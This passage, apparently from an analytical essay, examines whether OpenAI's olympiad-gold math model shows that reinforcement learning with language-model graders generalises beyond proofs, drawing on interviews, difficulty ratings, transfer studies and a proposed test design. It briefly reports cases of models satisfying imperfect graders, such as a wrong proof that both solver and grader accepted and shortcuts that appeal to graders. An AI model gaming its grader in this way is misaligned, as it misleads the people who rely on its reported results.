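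The conclusion is only that the result fits both possibilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general method had an 80 percent chance of reaching gold and a method limited to proofs and similar tasks had a 70 percent chance. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should then raise the probability of the general method from 50 percent to about 53 percent.

Premise 1 is questionable because the model wrote prose, which takes a lot of human work to check in practice. A month before the olympiad, Tao said of such proofs that "you can't hire enough humans to grade those", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. Research proofs are even harder to check. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the mathematicians behind the First Proof challenge found that AI systems, including GPT-5.2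 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, produced confidently worded proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up under expert review.

Premise 2 doesn't account for where the training signal comes from. Gradient descent responds only to the rewards a grader actually gives. If nobody had invented Lean, the same graders would have given the same proofs the same scores, and training would have produced the same weights. A formal check affects training only if developers run it or use graders who have learned from it.

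A better version of the premise is that proofs have an advantage because of the structure of the task. Proofs can be formalised because a small set of rules, the same in every subject, determines whether a step follows. A model that learned those rules could predict graders' verdicts on many different proofs, so training might teach a model the rules even if the graders made mistakes. The quality of a business plan probably doesn't depend on such a small set of rules, so the commenter's doubt about other tasks still applies.

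There is good evidence that models can learn to write proofs from imperfect graders. To choose a grader for their small model, Qu and colleagues subtracted each problem's average score from the score of every solution to it, then compared these differences with those from a reference grader. This measure doesn't penalize a grader that gives every solution one point too many, because training depends on which attempts score above average. A 20-billion-parameter grader did about as well as the alternatives, and did slightly worse when shown a reference solution.

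Moshkov and colleagues used no formal prover in their olympiad system. They trained one of its three models on 9,597 problems that the starting model could solve in one to three of four attempts, as judged by another language model. Official human graders gave the system a gold-level score, so it could do more than satisfy its own judges. The score doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, though, because the other two models also wrote proofs.

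Graders also pass on their errors. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) cites a related failure in which a system kept revising a proof until it settled on a wrong solution that both the solver and the grader judged essentially correct.

Premise 3 is largely untested. A checker for mathematical inferences might be useless for judging a historical argument, but practice at proofs could also teach a model habits that don't require a formal check, such as looking for counterexamples, rereading the question or admitting that an attempt has failed.

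Showing that a gold-level model has no internal verifier would therefore weaken the argument without proving OpenAI right, because the model might rely on written checks that only work in mathematics, or on shortcuts that appeal to mathematical graders. The commenter also made a second argument that doesn't depend on a verifier: specialised systems such as AlphaProof had already done well on olympiad problems, so a high score is not strong evidence of general intelligence.

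### What OpenAI has said about its training

The team's fullest account is its interview with Sequoia Capital. Wei said that the ideas had started coming together about six months earlier, and that the final push took a core team of three a couple of months. Improvement on hard-to-verify tasks first encouraged them. Brown added that the system ran many lines of work in parallel, partly by using several agents, but said the team probably couldn't go into much detail about the exact techniques.

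In the Scientific American interview *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Wei gave only a textbook definition of reinforcement learning when asked how they had trained the model. Hsu was a little more specific, listing "being able to grade outputs that aren't single answers" among the general-purpose contributions and saying that OpenAI was applying them beyond mathematics.

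The public statements omit most of the facts the dispute depends on, including who or what graded the training proofs, how often the grades were wrong, and whether the training data included formal proofs. The critic Gary Marcus asked about the model's architecture, its cost per problem, its data and how well the results would transfer to other sciences, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI had disclosed none of this. Press reports discussed on LessWrong described a "universal verifier", a language model that grades another model's answers after researching them, but gave few technical details. DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that a published method of this general kind can work, but it doesn't show that OpenAI used it.

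Participants in the original thread looked for clues in the proofs, which are terse and often ungrammatical. One guessed that the style reflected whatever OpenAI used to grade proofs automatically. Others had seen much the same style in models' chains of thought after heavy reinforcement learning, so it is weak evidence about the grader.

OpenAI's claim of generality is mainly about its method. When Sequoia's interviewer asked whether being great at competition mathematics makes a model great at everything else, Wei answered that the team had focused on general techniques for improving reinforcement learning. Such techniques can still produce a specialised model. In a discussion among Lean users (Asher and Jiang, 2025), Jiang found it hard to believe, without clear evidence, that OpenAI had not tuned the model to the olympiad. Brown's posts, which *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces,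 mention "collecting, curating, and training on high-quality math data". OpenAI maintains that it did "very little" to optimise the model for the olympiad, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*.

There is some evidence that the method applies broadly. OpenAI's Jerry Tworek said that the same reinforcement learning system had helped train ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and a model that came second in an AtCoder programming contest. But software scores the contest programs, so that result isn't evidence that the method works on tasks without an automatic grader. ChatGPT Agent is closer to what the commenter had in mind, but its work may have been graded differently from the proofs, even though the training system was the same.

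OpenAI's researchers also accept part of the commenter's point. Wei told Scientific American that mathematics is a good testing ground because people can agree on whether a proof is correct more easily than on how good a poem is. In The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, Bubeck also lists checkable answers as an advantage of mathematics, and he expects progress in other sciences because the training methods are general. But because people agree more easily about proofs, mathematics is an easy test for a method meant to work where people disagree.

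### How hard were the five problems?

Epoch AI argued in August 2025 that the olympiad was a poor test of new capabilities. Its analysis uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on a scale where 25 is medium and 50 is "brutal".

| Problem | Field | Rating | Epoch AI's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Easy for people after one insight; the models used long algebra instead |
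| 2 | Geometry | 20 | A long grind |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | The obvious approach works |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Straightforward, with many cases |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | The obvious approach works |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Needs creativity and abstraction; neither OpenAI's nor Google's model solved it |

Earlier systems had solved harder problems than the first five. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had as many as five problems rated 25 or below. The contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so it could not show a moderate improvement in the new models.

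The ratings measure difficulty for people, which is not quite the same as difficulty for models. Problem 1 was the easiest for people, but no publicly available model solved it in tests by MathArena, a group that evaluates models on contests. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved Problem 3 in those tests, but in the best of four attempts, each of which it had selected from 32 candidates. OpenAI's model made one submission per problem, but it used parallel computation, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many drafts the model discarded.

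Epoch AI credits the new models with greater reliability because they solved five problems without a logical gap. It also partly agrees with OpenAI that writing proofs is a hard-to-verify task. Prose proofs can't be checked automatically, but mathematicians have well-developed standards for judging them, and the result showed that models can meet such standards when the reasoning isn't too hard. This analysis is equally compatible with an internal verifier, more written checking, or choosing among more drafts, since any of these could make a model more reliable.

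### Has training on graded proofs helped elsewhere?

Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published test in *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to prove textbook exercises while looking things up in the book. A language model judged each proof against a solution hidden from the model being trained, and a proof earned the main reward only if all eight separate reviews accepted it. The model earned a bonus for consulting the book on problems it solved, and a second judge rated how useful each consultation was.

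Accuracy on new exercises rose from 51.5 to 79.5 percent. On probability and statistics, which the researchers kept out of this training, it rose from 56.8 to 86.7 percent. A version that trained on proofs without textbooks also improved on those subjects, from 60.8 to 74.1 percent. Training with a proof grader can therefore improve accuracy in branches of mathematics that the training left out.

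The gains outside mathematics were much smaller. The model that trained with textbooks improved by 1.7 percentage points on BrowseComp-Plus, which involves searching through documents, and by 2.3 points on CL-bench, which tests learning from supplied material. It also did better on these benchmarks than the version that trained without textbooks, which suggests that practice at finding and using information in long documents accounts for at least part of the gain. BrowseComp-Plus is also not well suited to testing whether models can learn hard-to-verify tasks, because its answers are short and easy to check.

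Other transfer results have the same limitation. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model only on mathematics and tested it on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The model scored 30.9 percent with a new reward scheme and 28.3 percent with a standard one. The questions are multiple choice, and the scores compare two kinds of mathematical training, neither of which used a proof grader.

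The manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* are stronger evidence of mathematical ability than an olympiad score. But they don't show that models can learn hard-to-verify tasks either, because they are also from mathematics, where OpenAI now uses formal checks.

### What a fair test would need

Testing OpenAI's claim about its method requires a different experiment from testing the hope that a model trained on proofs will improve at other things. To test that hope, researchers could train one copy of a model on prose proofs graded by a language model, and another on mathematics problems with numerical answers, using the same amount of computation. They would then compare both with the untrained original on a task such as finding the flaw in an experimental design. If both trained copies improved equally, the benefit would come from mathematical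 practice in general, not from learning to satisfy a proof grader.

To test the method, researchers would train a model directly on the new task in the same way, with a language model grading experimental designs instead of proofs. Failure would count against OpenAI's claim even if the proof-trained model had improved, while success would support the claim provided that the model that supplied the rewards did not also judge the final designs.

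In both experiments, human experts should judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The researchers should also report how often the experts agree, since a model can't reliably satisfy a standard that the experts don't share. For some tasks, laboratories could eventually replace the experts' judgments by running the proposed experiments and seeing which ones give a clear result.

Detecting small effects would require many expert comparisons. If experts preferred the trained model's answer 55 percent of the time, researchers would need about 780 independent comparisons for an 80 percent chance of distinguishing that preference from an even split at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the preference were 52 percent, they would need about 4,900.

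The tasks should also vary in how far explicit rules determine the answer. In this respect, applying a tax code is similar to checking a proof, diagnosing a failed experiment is less similar, and judging a short story is very different. If the commenter is right about why training on proofs works, the gains should be smaller on tasks where rules determine less of the answer, even when experts agree equally often. If OpenAI's method is as general as its researchers believe, the gains should depend much more on how well the graders can judge the answers than on whether anyone could formalise the task.
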